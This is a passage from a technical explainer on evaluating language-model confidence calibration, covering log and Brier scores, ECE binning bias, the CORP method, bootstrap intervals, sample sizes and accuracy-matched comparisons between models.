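The choice therefore depends on which errors matter. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the log score as giving more weight to precision near 0 and 1, while the Brier score weights precision more evenly across the scale. The Brier score gives the same penalty for stating 0.99 when the true chance is 0.999 as for stating 0.500 when the true chance is 0.509. The log score gives the first error about 40 times the penalty of the second. That seems right for an agent that runs thousands of commands unsupervised, because the first error means predicting one failure in 100 when the true rate is one in 1,000. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence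 is less dangerous.

If the evaluator scores the probabilities of all the options in a multiple-choice test, the log score depends only on the probability of the correct option, while the Brier score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. This difference disappears when the only outcomes to forecast are "right" and "wrong", because one probability determines the other.

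### Confidences of 0 and 1

A wrong answer with confidence 1 has an infinite log score, because the model gave zero probability to what happened. The model's average score is then infinite too, however many other answers it gets right. This is a practical problem for language models, which often state 100% when asked for a percentage. The Brier score avoids the problem because it is at most 1 for any answer.

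The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces 0 with a small floor, such as 0.01, and 1 with one minus that floor before taking logarithms. This keeps the score finite, but the choice of floor can decide the ranking. Suppose two models each get 95 of 100 answers right. Model A assigns a probability of 1 to all its right answers and one wrong answer, and 0 to its other four wrong answers. Model B assigns 0.95 to every answer. A's Brier score is 0.010 and B's is 0.0475, so A is clearly ahead.

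| Floor | Log score of A | Log score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0.199 |
| One in a billion | 0.207 | 0.199 |
| One in a million | 0.138 | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.199 |

Model A's confidence identifies four of its five errors without flagging any correct answers, while model B's identifies none. Yet B ranks first on the log score if the floor is one in a billion or lower. Evaluators who publish log scores should therefore state the floor and use the same one for every model. When models state whole percentages, 0.005 is a defensible choice, since any belief above 99.5% rounds to 100%.

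Weijs and colleagues take a stricter view and advise against giving zero probability to anything that could happen. Someone who took a zero literally and reasoned consistently could never revise it, whatever evidence came later. But they also point out that the log score's infinite penalty when such an event happens does not mean the event does infinite harm. For example, a reservoir operator who prepares for an inflow of exactly 200 cubic metres per second is almost as well prepared for 210. The log score fits a gambler who reinvests all winnings in every race and is ruined by one loss on a supposed certainty. Few people who rely on a model's answers risk that much on each one.

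### The grouping term

Two questions can have the same stated confidence but very different true chances of being answered correctly. The three-part split can't show this difference because it uses only the share of right answers at each confidence level.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, isolate the resulting loss for any proper score. Let q be the true chance of a right answer, given everything on record about the question, such as its topic and wording. For the Brier score, their identity is:

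Brier score = average of (c − s)² + average of (q − s)² + average of q(1 − q)

The first average is the calibration term. The second is the *grouping term*, which measures how much the chances vary among questions with the same confidence. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. The last two averages add up to the refinement term, which is the part of the score that remains after recalibration.

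In their example, the outcome has a 90% chance in half the cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and the forecaster always states 0.5. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The grouping term accounts for 0.16 of the Brier score of 0.25, and the remaining uncertainty accounts for 0.09. Under the log score, the grouping term is 0.368 out of 0.693, which equals the information each case's features add about the outcome once the forecast is known.

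The same problem could affect the newer model's 80 answers at confidence 0.95, of which 75% are right. Every question might have had a 75% chance of being answered correctly, or 40 geography questions might have had a 95% chance and 40 questions about sports awards a 55% chance. Both cases would give the same counts of right and wrong answers, and so the same calibration term and resolution. In the second case, though, the grouping term would contribute 0.032 to the model's Brier score, or 0.095 to its log score, even if the other 20 questions all had equal chances.

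Recalibration would change 0.95 to 0.75 for both topics. The model would then be calibrated overall but underconfident about geography and overconfident about sports awards. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that no adjustment based on the stated confidence alone can reduce the grouping term. Reducing it requires more information, in this case the topic.

How the refinement term divides into grouping loss and remaining uncertainty depends on how much the evaluator records. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its chance of being correct on that question is either 0 or 1. An evaluator who could identify every question would therefore have no remaining uncertainty, and the whole refinement term would be grouping loss. If the evaluator recorded only the topic, much of that loss would look irreducible.

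Measuring the grouping term therefore requires more than confidences and outcomes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating q with a strong reference model that uses each case's features. If a language model's answers vary between runs, an evaluator could also ask it each question many times and count how often it answers correctly.

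## Estimating the parts from a limited number of questions

The calculations for the older and the newer model treated their counts as true frequencies. But the 100 questions are a sample, and another 100 of the same kind would give different counts. This sampling error makes all three terms less certain. It also raises the calibration term and resolution on average, so a small test tends to make a model look worse calibrated and better at discriminating than it is.

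### Exact values and bins

If a model states only a few different percentages, an evaluator can group answers by exact value, as in the derivation of Murphy's identity. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many models default to a small set of stated values, most of them high. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so grouping by exact value would put each answer in its own group. Every group would then be all right or all wrong, and resolution would reach its maximum even if the probabilities were unrelated to correctness.

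The usual solution is to put answers with similar confidence into bins. For each bin b, let n_b be the number of answers, c_b their average confidence and s_b the share that are right. With n answers in total:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |c_b − s_b|

Calibration term = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × (c_b − s_b)²

The ECE is never larger than the square root of the calibration term, and the two are equal only if every bin has a gap of the same size. For the newer model, the ECE is 0.23 and the square root is 0.238. Some papers report the square root under the name ECE. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer squared gaps because these are more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm.

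Binning can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.72 to ten answers, nine of them right, and 0.78 to another ten, six of them right. The gap between confidence and the share of right answers is 0.18 in each group. In a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the two gaps cancel, because average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.75. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation and sampling noise as the two errors that any estimate of ECE has to account for.

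Wide bins can also hide discrimination. With ten equal-width bins, the newer model's answers at 0.85 and 0.95 fall into different bins. With five, they fall into the same bin, and the model's estimated resolution drops from 0.010 to zero. The calibration term becomes 0.0529, and the three terms add up to 0.2629 instead of the true Brier score of 0.2565.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the frequency of rain in Niamey, Niger, against the forecast probability. Using 9, 10 and 11 bins gave three drastically different plots of the same forecasts. In a later paper with the same main title, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quote a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or not.

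Roelofs and colleagues report that most researchers use 15 bins of equal width, but found in simulations that bins with equal numbers of answers work better. Equal-sized bins are hard to form when models state their confidence as a percentage, because many answers can share the same value. If 80 of 100 answers have confidence 0.95, for example, making bins of ten answers requires splitting identical values arbitrarily. The best number of bins depends on the size of the test, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin if there are few bins, while using many bins leaves too few answers in each. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimizes an upper bound on the bias of the estimate.

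### Calibration error by chance

A perfectly calibrated model might answer 100 questions with slightly different confidences, all close to 0.7. If an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins of ten, each bin should contain about seven right answers, but chance will often produce six or eight, and sometimes five or nine.

The number of right answers in a bin follows a binomial distribution, so the share of right answers has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.116. The ECE averages ten such gaps, so this model has an expected ECE of about 0.12, although its true calibration error is zero. (The exact binomial calculation gives 0.112 if every confidence is exactly 0.7.) This expected ECE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions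 per bin, so with ten bins of 100 it is still about 0.037.

The calibration term has the same problem. The expected squared gap is 0.21 / 10 = 0.021 in each bin, and therefore also on average across bins. In general, using k bins with n questions adds about k × 0.21 / n to the term at this accuracy, so doubling the number of bins doubles the bias.

Resolution is inflated because it measures how much the share of right answers differs between bins, and chance creates such differences. If every question has a 70% chance of a right answer, the true resolution is zero, but its expected estimate is 9 × 0.21 / 100 = 0.019. The factor is nine because the ten shares are compared with their own average. This expected estimate is almost twice the resolution of 0.010 calculated for the newer model. The two biases nearly cancel in the total, and the Brier score is unbiased even when its parts are not.

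Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias in ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Chance is about as likely to shrink a bin's true gap as to widen it when that gap is large, but any deviation from a true gap of zero increases the ECE. A small test therefore understates the advantage of a well-calibrated model over a poorly calibrated one.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, tested four open models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and recorded each model's stated confidence. With 20 bins, the ECEs were 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. After accounting for chance, only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated.

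### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a method called CORP that removes the need to choose bins. It fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches the outcomes, on the assumption that higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of being right.

1. Sort the answers by confidence, from lowest to highest, and put equal confidences into one block.
2. Give each block the share of its answers that are right. For a single answer, this is 0 or 1.
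3. Wherever a block has a higher share than the next one, merge the two and recalculate the share. Repeat until the shares never fall as confidence rises. This is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.
4. Use each block's share as the recalibrated confidence of its answers.
5. Calculate the Brier score of the stated confidence, of the recalibrated confidence, and of a constant equal to the overall accuracy.

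As in Siegert's version of the decomposition, the miscalibration term is the first score minus the second, the discrimination term is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty term is the third. The same steps work for the log score and every other proper score.

Here are eight answers, four of them right.

| Confidence | Outcome | Recalibrated | Squared error, stated | Squared error, recalibrated |
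|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.49 | 0.444 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.16 | 0.111 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.09 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The answer at 0.3 is right and the one at 0.4 is wrong, so they merge into a block with a share of 1/2. The next answer, at 0.5, has a lower share of 0, so it joins the block and the share becomes 1/3. The right answer at 0.7 merges with the wrong one at 0.8. Their share of 1/2 is lower than the share of 1 at 0.6, so that answer joins them too, giving 2/3. The shares now rise from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the merging stops.

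The Brier score is 1.84 / 8 = 0.230 for the stated confidence, 1.333 / 8 = 0.167 for the recalibrated confidence, and 0.250 for a constant 0.5. Miscalibration is 0.230 − 0.167 = 0.063, discrimination is 0.250 − 0.167 = 0.083, and uncertainty is 0.250. The ECE of the same eight answers is 0.05 with two bins of four and 0.35 with four bins of two.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the three terms are never negative and that, for the Brier score, they equal Murphy's terms if the share of right answers never falls as stated confidence rises. Both the older and the newer model meet this condition, so CORP would reproduce the earlier results.

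The results differ when the assumption fails. For the earlier model that gave confidence 0.1 to its 60 right answers and 0.9 to its 40 wrong ones, Murphy's resolution is at its maximum of 0.24. CORP merges all the answers into one block with a share correct of 0.6, so discrimination is zero and miscalibration is 0.57. CORP's result is sensible for a ranking, since users expect higher confidence to mean that an answer is more likely to be right, but it hides the fact that this model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in reverse.

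Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption for models trained to maximize the likelihood of the right answer, whose curves should be non-decreasing if the test is large enough. Their argument may not extend to percentages that a language model writes as text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* reports no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. If that is right, CORP would find almost no discrimination in those models.

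Recent papers, including *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), apply CORP to language models. But the method doesn't eliminate chance effects, because it fits the curve to the same answers it scores. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that the fit can be optimistic on small samples. For the calibrated model with 100 confidences near 0.7, the expected estimates are about 0.011 for miscalibration and 0.009 for discrimination. These are roughly half the values for ten bins, but they still exceed the true values, which are close to zero.

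### Correcting the bias

An evaluator can predict the size of the chance gaps and subtract it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a correction by Ferro and Fricker that subtracts s_b(1 − s_b) / (n_b − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. The correction also subtracts the average of these amounts from resolution, then adds a(1 − a) / (n − 1), where a is the overall accuracy, to both resolution and the uncertainty term. These changes together leave the total unchanged.

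For the newer model, the correction lowers the calibration term from 0.0565 to 0.0520 and resolution from 0.010 to 0.0076. The older model's calibration term becomes −0.0031. The corrected term averages zero for calibrated models, so it must sometimes be negative. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back part of the bias.

Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts. The uncorrected calibration term and resolution were both too high by about 0.003 on average. The correction changed these average errors to about −0.001 and −0.0003, respectively. It did not reduce the variation between sets, which had a standard deviation of about 0.012 for the calibration term.

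Correcting the estimate of calibration error allows finer bins. In an experiment on image classifiers, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) looked for the most accurate recalibrated model whose calibration error was certifiably below 1.5%. The corrected estimate allowed 100 bins, while the uncorrected one allowed only 15 and led to a model with 13% higher squared error.

Another approach is to fit the recalibration on some questions and score it on others, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado do. The evaluator can split the questions into, say, five parts and test on each part once. The resulting estimate tends to err in the opposite direction. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that a poorly fitted recalibration can only lower the expected estimate, so a small test may miss real miscalibration.

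### Intervals and paired comparisons

The bootstrap is the most common way to get a confidence interval for any of the terms. The evaluator draws 100 questions at random with replacement from a test of 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the term. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Different wordings of the same question are not independent, so the evaluator should draw them together, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

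When two models answer the same questions, each draw should keep their answers to each question together, and the interval should be for the difference between the models. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lets researchers detect differences several times smaller than they could without these methods.

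The older model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and the newer one answered 70. Suppose both models got 55 questions right, only the older model got another five, and only the newer model got another 15. The paired standard error of the ten-point difference is √(0.20 − 0.10²) / 10 = 0.044, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.067 and an interval from −3 to 23 points, which would leave it unclear whether accuracy had improved.

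The newer model's loss of discrimination is clear even without pairing. With the group sizes held fixed, the approximate 95% interval for resolution is 0.050 to 0.141 for the older model and 0 to 0.038 for the newer one.

The bootstrap works badly when calibration error is close to zero, because it treats the observed gaps as real and adds new chance gaps to them. In the example with ten bins of ten, the calibration term is 0.021 by chance in the original test and averages about 0.04 in the resamples. Sun and colleagues found that, with 100 simulated data points and a small true error, bootstrap intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave an interval of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while their own method gave 0% to 8.3%.

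A safer way to check for miscalibration is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, repeatedly draws random outcomes as if those confidences were the true chances, and calculates the ECE or CORP miscalibration each time. If the real value is no larger than most of the simulated ones, chance can explain it. Dimitriadis and colleagues use such simulations to draw a band around the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration. Where a model's curve leaves the band, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But passing the check doesn't prove good calibration, since a small test can miss large errors. For evidence of good calibration, the evaluator can use the bands from *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022), which are valid at any sample size if the true curve is non-decreasing.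 If the whole band lies close to the diagonal, the evaluator can conclude that the model is nearly calibrated.

Differences in discrimination can be detectable even when differences in calibration are too small to detect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence, whose ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043. The interval for the difference between the lowest and highest ECE included zero, but agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The sources covered partly different questions, so the comparison is not fully paired.

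### How many questions

The precision of an AUROC estimate often depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. A model with 95% accuracy gets only five of 100 questions wrong. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so moving one of those five from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower AUROC by 0.2. With 100 wrong answers, the same change would lower it by 0.01.

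Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test predictions of uncommon diseases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large set of health records and concluded that a test needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it to assess calibration in more detail.

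For language models, a reasonable rule of thumb is at least 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each model, and preferably 200 of each. When accuracy is high, wrong answers are scarcer, so they determine how many questions the test needs.

| Accuracy | Questions for 100 wrong answers | Questions for 200 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 330 | 670 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
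| 99% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would be enough for a model with 95% accuracy but not for one with 99%. Small agent benchmarks have too few questions even for models with much lower accuracy. Asking the same questions repeatedly helps less than adding new ones, because the extra wrong answers mostly come from the same few questions.

The rule is only a starting point. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that simulations tailored to the model and the population give more reliable sample sizes than fixed rules. To compare two language models, an evaluator could simulate outcomes from the models' confidences in a pilot test and increase the number of questions until the interval for the difference in their resolution is narrow enough to rank them.

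## Comparing calibration between models of unequal accuracy

A difference in ECE between two models can be hard to interpret, even on a very large test. Each model forecasts whether its own answers are right, so models with unequal accuracy forecast different events, which happen at different rates. A model can therefore get a lower ECE just by answering more questions correctly. Researchers have proposed corrections, but some penalize perfectly calibrated models.

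### Own answers and shared options

On a multiple-choice test with four options, where each letter is the right answer equally often, a stronger model might give its top option a probability of 0.8 and be right 80% of the time. A weaker model might give its top option 0.5 and be right 50% of the time. Both divide the remaining probability equally among the other three options. If those three are equally likely to be right, both models are perfectly calibrated.

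An evaluator can score each model's confidence in its own answer, as in the examples so far, or score the probabilities it assigns to all four options against the correct one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) takes the second approach, with a Brier score that sums the squared errors over the options. Assigning equal probability to K options scores 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 for four options. Because each answer letter is correct equally often in this test, 0.75 is also the Brier score's uncertainty term for every model.

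| What the evaluator scores | Term | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | Uncertainty term | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Own answer | Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Own answer | Brier score | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| All four options | Uncertainty term | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| All four options | Resolution | 0.403 | 0.083 |
| All four options | Brier score | 0.347 | 0.667 |

The stronger model scores better whether the models assign probabilities to a shared set of options or to their own answers. Its greater knowledge raises resolution when the options are shared, but reduces the uncertainty term when each model is scored on its own answers. Resolution then measures only how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

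When open-ended questions have no list of options, the evaluator can show every model the same written answers and ask how likely each is to be right, but models may not treat these answers like their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model that is well calibrated when judging other people's answers may therefore be overconfident about its own.

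### How accuracy lowers calibration error

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its ECE is the distance between the two. If the model is overconfident, so that a is below q:

ECE = q − a

With confidence q fixed at 0.95 for every answer, raising accuracy a from 60% to 80% lowers the ECE from 0.35 to 0.15. Yang and colleagues show that the Brier score in this case is q² + a(1 − 2q), which falls from 0.3625 to 0.1825.

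They also prove a more general version. Suppose two models distribute their confidence identically over their right answers, with average m₁, and identically over their wrong answers, with average m₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, then:

Difference in ECE = difference in accuracy × (1 − m₁ + m₀)

If average confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, each ten-point gain in accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.09.

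This fall in ECE is real. A user who takes a confidence of 0.95 at face value overestimates accuracy by 15 points with the more accurate model and by 35 with the other. But the fall does not show that the more accurate model is better at judging its own answers, because calibration depends on both confidence and accuracy, and a change in either can improve it.

Higher accuracy can also make calibration worse. An underconfident model has an ECE of a − q, which grows as the model becomes more accurate. A model that adjusts its confidence to match its accuracy has an ECE of zero at any accuracy. The ECE is therefore low for models whose accuracy happens to be close to the confidence they usually state, whether that accuracy is high or low.

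### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this hard-easy effect in 11 language models and preregistered their analyses. Across all question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. But on SciQ (science questions) and SAT-EN (reading comprehension), where accuracy was mostly above 90%, every model except Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident.

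Some of their results show how much this matters for a ranking. LSAT-AR is a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| LSAT-AR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
| SciQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 95% | 0.05 |
| SciQ | o3 | 98% | 83% | 0.15 |

On the logic puzzles, the two models' average confidence differed by only 12 points while their accuracy differed by 60, so nearly all of the gap in ECE came from accuracy. Only 86 puzzles remained after exclusions, but a 60-point difference is far too large to be chance. On SciQ, o3 was more accurate than the other model but had three times its ECE, because o3 was underconfident.

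These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. From the hardest version (within 1 year) to the easiest (within 20 years), the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the real probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

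The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models, all of which overstated their accuracy more on hard tasks than on standard ones. The Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident on standard tasks to 19.6 points overconfident on hard ones.

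A test that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so the hard-easy effect influences any ECE ranking of models with unequal accuracy. Changing the test's difficulty could change the ranking.

Two of the question sets used by Michael and colleagues largely avoid the problem of unequal accuracy. On LifeEval, no model could score above 56.8% on average, and all of them scored between 48% and 55%. Their ECEs still ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. Some models may have memorized the life tables, which would improve both their guesses and their confidence estimates. On HaluEval, every model judged the same prewritten answers, 52% of which were right. o3 had an average confidence of 54% and an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96% and an ECE of 0.45. Differences in accuracy can't explain either result, so these models differ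 in how they assign confidence.

### Three ways of matching accuracy

Most benchmarks aren't designed to equalize accuracy between models. Yang and colleagues try to equalize it afterwards with accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways.

- *Instance-aligned* comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Both models then have the same accuracy on what remains.
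- *Distribution-aligned* comparison keeps all the answers but reweights those of the more accurate model. To lower its accuracy from a to a target t, each right answer gets a weight of t / a and each wrong answer gets (1 − t) / (1 − a).
- *Candidate-aligned* comparison pools the two models' answers to each question and asks both models how likely each answer in the pool is to be right.

They applied ACE to eight pairs of open models. Three pairs compared a small and a large model: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five compared a model with itself at two levels of reasoning: three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and both sizes of GPT-OSS at high and low effort.

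Each pair answered questions from five datasets. TriviaQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning part of LiveBench test reasoning. The number of questions ranged from 198 for GPQA Diamond to 2,841 for MMLU-Pro. Confidence came from three sources: a stated score from 0 to 100, P(True), and agreement among ten answers to the same question.

Before matching, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to accompany a larger advantage in ECE. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.67 over the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The confound would produce this correlation, but it would also arise if more accurate models were better at assigning confidence. The matched comparisons are meant to distinguish these explanations.

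The two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, with stated confidence, show how the result can depend on the comparison.

| Comparison | ECE of the 7B model | ECE of the 72B model | Lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.328 | 0.206 | 72B |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | 7B, barely |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | 7B |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | 72B |

The larger model got 71.7% of these questions right and the smaller one 41.4%. To lower the larger model's weighted accuracy to 41.4%, the distribution-aligned comparison gives each of its right answers a weight of 0.58 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.07. Each wrong answer therefore counts more than three times as much as a right one, and the ECE nearly doubles.

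Yang and colleagues define a ranking reversal as a case where the matched comparison favours a different model from the unmatched one. In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the source of confidence, the metric and the type of matching. In comparisons of more and less thinking, the rate reached 65% in one setting, which used agreement among answers as the source of confidence and a shared pool of candidates. With stated confidence, up to 60% of the thinking rankings reversed in distribution-aligned comparisons and up to 50% in instance-aligned ones. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracy differed by more than ten points, but the rate didn't rise further as the gap widened beyond that.

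Each of these highest rates comes from only 15 comparisons (three size pairs on five datasets), so a single reversal moves the rate by almost seven percentage points. Over all 720 comparisons, 265 rankings reversed, or 37%. Many of those reversals were narrow. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 remained reversals in at least 95% of the resamples, so about one in six of all comparisons had a fairly stable reversal.

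They recommend the distribution-aligned comparison as the default because it uses every answer and, in 79% of cases, agreed with the instance-aligned comparison on whether a ranking reversed. They suggest the instance-aligned comparison as a check and the candidate-aligned one as a diagnostic.

### What matching on outcomes measures

A simple way to test a correction is to apply it to calibrated models, such as the two described earlier. One always outputs a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, and the other always outputs 0.5 and is right 50% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0.

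The distribution-aligned comparison reduces the stronger model's accuracy to 50% by giving each right answer a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then have a total weight of 50, and so do the 20 wrong ones. The stated confidence is still 0.8, so the ECE becomes 0.3. The weaker model's ECE is still 0, so the comparison ranks it as better calibrated.

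The ranking by Brier score reverses too. Reweighting raises the stronger model's score from 0.16 to 0.34, while the weaker model's score stays at 0.25. So a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong, since it can happen when both models are perfectly calibrated.

To get an ECE of 0 after reweighting, the stronger model would have to state 0.5 for answers that are right 80% of the time. The comparison thus rewards underconfidence in the more accurate model. In general, reweighting from accuracy a to t multiplies the odds of a right answer at every confidence level by the same factor:

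[t / (1 − t)] / [a / (1 − a)]

Here the factor is 1/4, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into even odds. Any model that was calibrated before will be miscalibrated afterwards, unless it assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1.

Instance-aligned comparison has a related problem. Suppose the stronger model gets 80 of 100 questions right, including all 50 that the weaker model gets right. The comparison drops the 30 questions on which they differ and keeps the 50 that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong. Accuracy on these 70 questions is 71%, so the stronger model has an ECE of 0.09 and the weaker one 0.21. Both models now look miscalibrated, and this time the stronger one looks better calibrated than the weaker one. Both ECE figures would change if the models' right answers overlapped differently.

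Murphy and Winkler pointed out in 1987 that an evaluator can compare forecasts with outcomes by starting from either one. Measuring calibration means starting from the forecast, for example by checking how often it rained when the forecaster said 80%. Selecting or reweighting answers by whether they were right starts from the outcome instead, like checking what the forecaster had said on the days when it rained.

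Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how misleading it can be to group forecasts by outcome. They simulated 10,000 observations and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all observations, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. But over the highest 5% of observations, the extremist had the smaller error, 1.16 against 1.35. Forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters therefore have an incentive to predict disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely separating forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, and recommends grouping them by the stated prediction instead.

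The incentive for language models is to express low confidence. If a calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9, one of them should be wrong. That answer looks badly overconfident on its own, but the model could have lowered its confidence in only that answer if it had been able to tell it apart from the other nine.

The matched comparisons are still useful for other questions. Confidence on wrong answers shows how convincing a model's mistakes will look, which matters to users who can't check them. Instance-aligned comparison is a good way to study this, since it uses questions that both models got wrong. Distribution-aligned comparison estimates what a model's ECE would be on a harder test if its confidence on right answers and on wrong ones stayed the same. This assumption is at least partly realistic because of the hard-easy effect, in which confidence falls less than accuracy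 as questions get harder.

Candidate-aligned comparison is the only one of the three that measures calibration in the usual sense. Both models judge the same answers, and the evaluator groups the judgments by confidence. A calibrated judge gets an ECE of 0, however accurately it answers questions itself. The weakness is that judging answers is a different task from producing them. The pool of answers also depends on which two models the evaluator compares, so a model's ECE can change with its rival.

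The *Balanced Brier Score* is another correction based on outcomes. In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (ACL 2026), Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues studied language models fine-tuned to classify text. These models were more accurate than logistic regression, an older statistical method known for good calibration, but markedly overconfident. ECE and the ordinary Brier score sometimes ranked them as better calibrated anyway, because right answers greatly outnumbered wrong ones and hid the overconfidence on errors. The Balanced Brier Score balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. By this measure, the language models were substantially worse calibrated, which agrees with their calibration curves.

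Balancing exposes confident errors that high accuracy would otherwise hide, but it also removes the share of right answers in each bin, which calibration depends on. If right and wrong answers had exactly equal weight, a bin at confidence 0.9 would score (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 whether 90% or 50% of its answers were right. Such a score is best read as a measure of confident errors, alongside a calibration curve.

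### AUROC and normalized resolution

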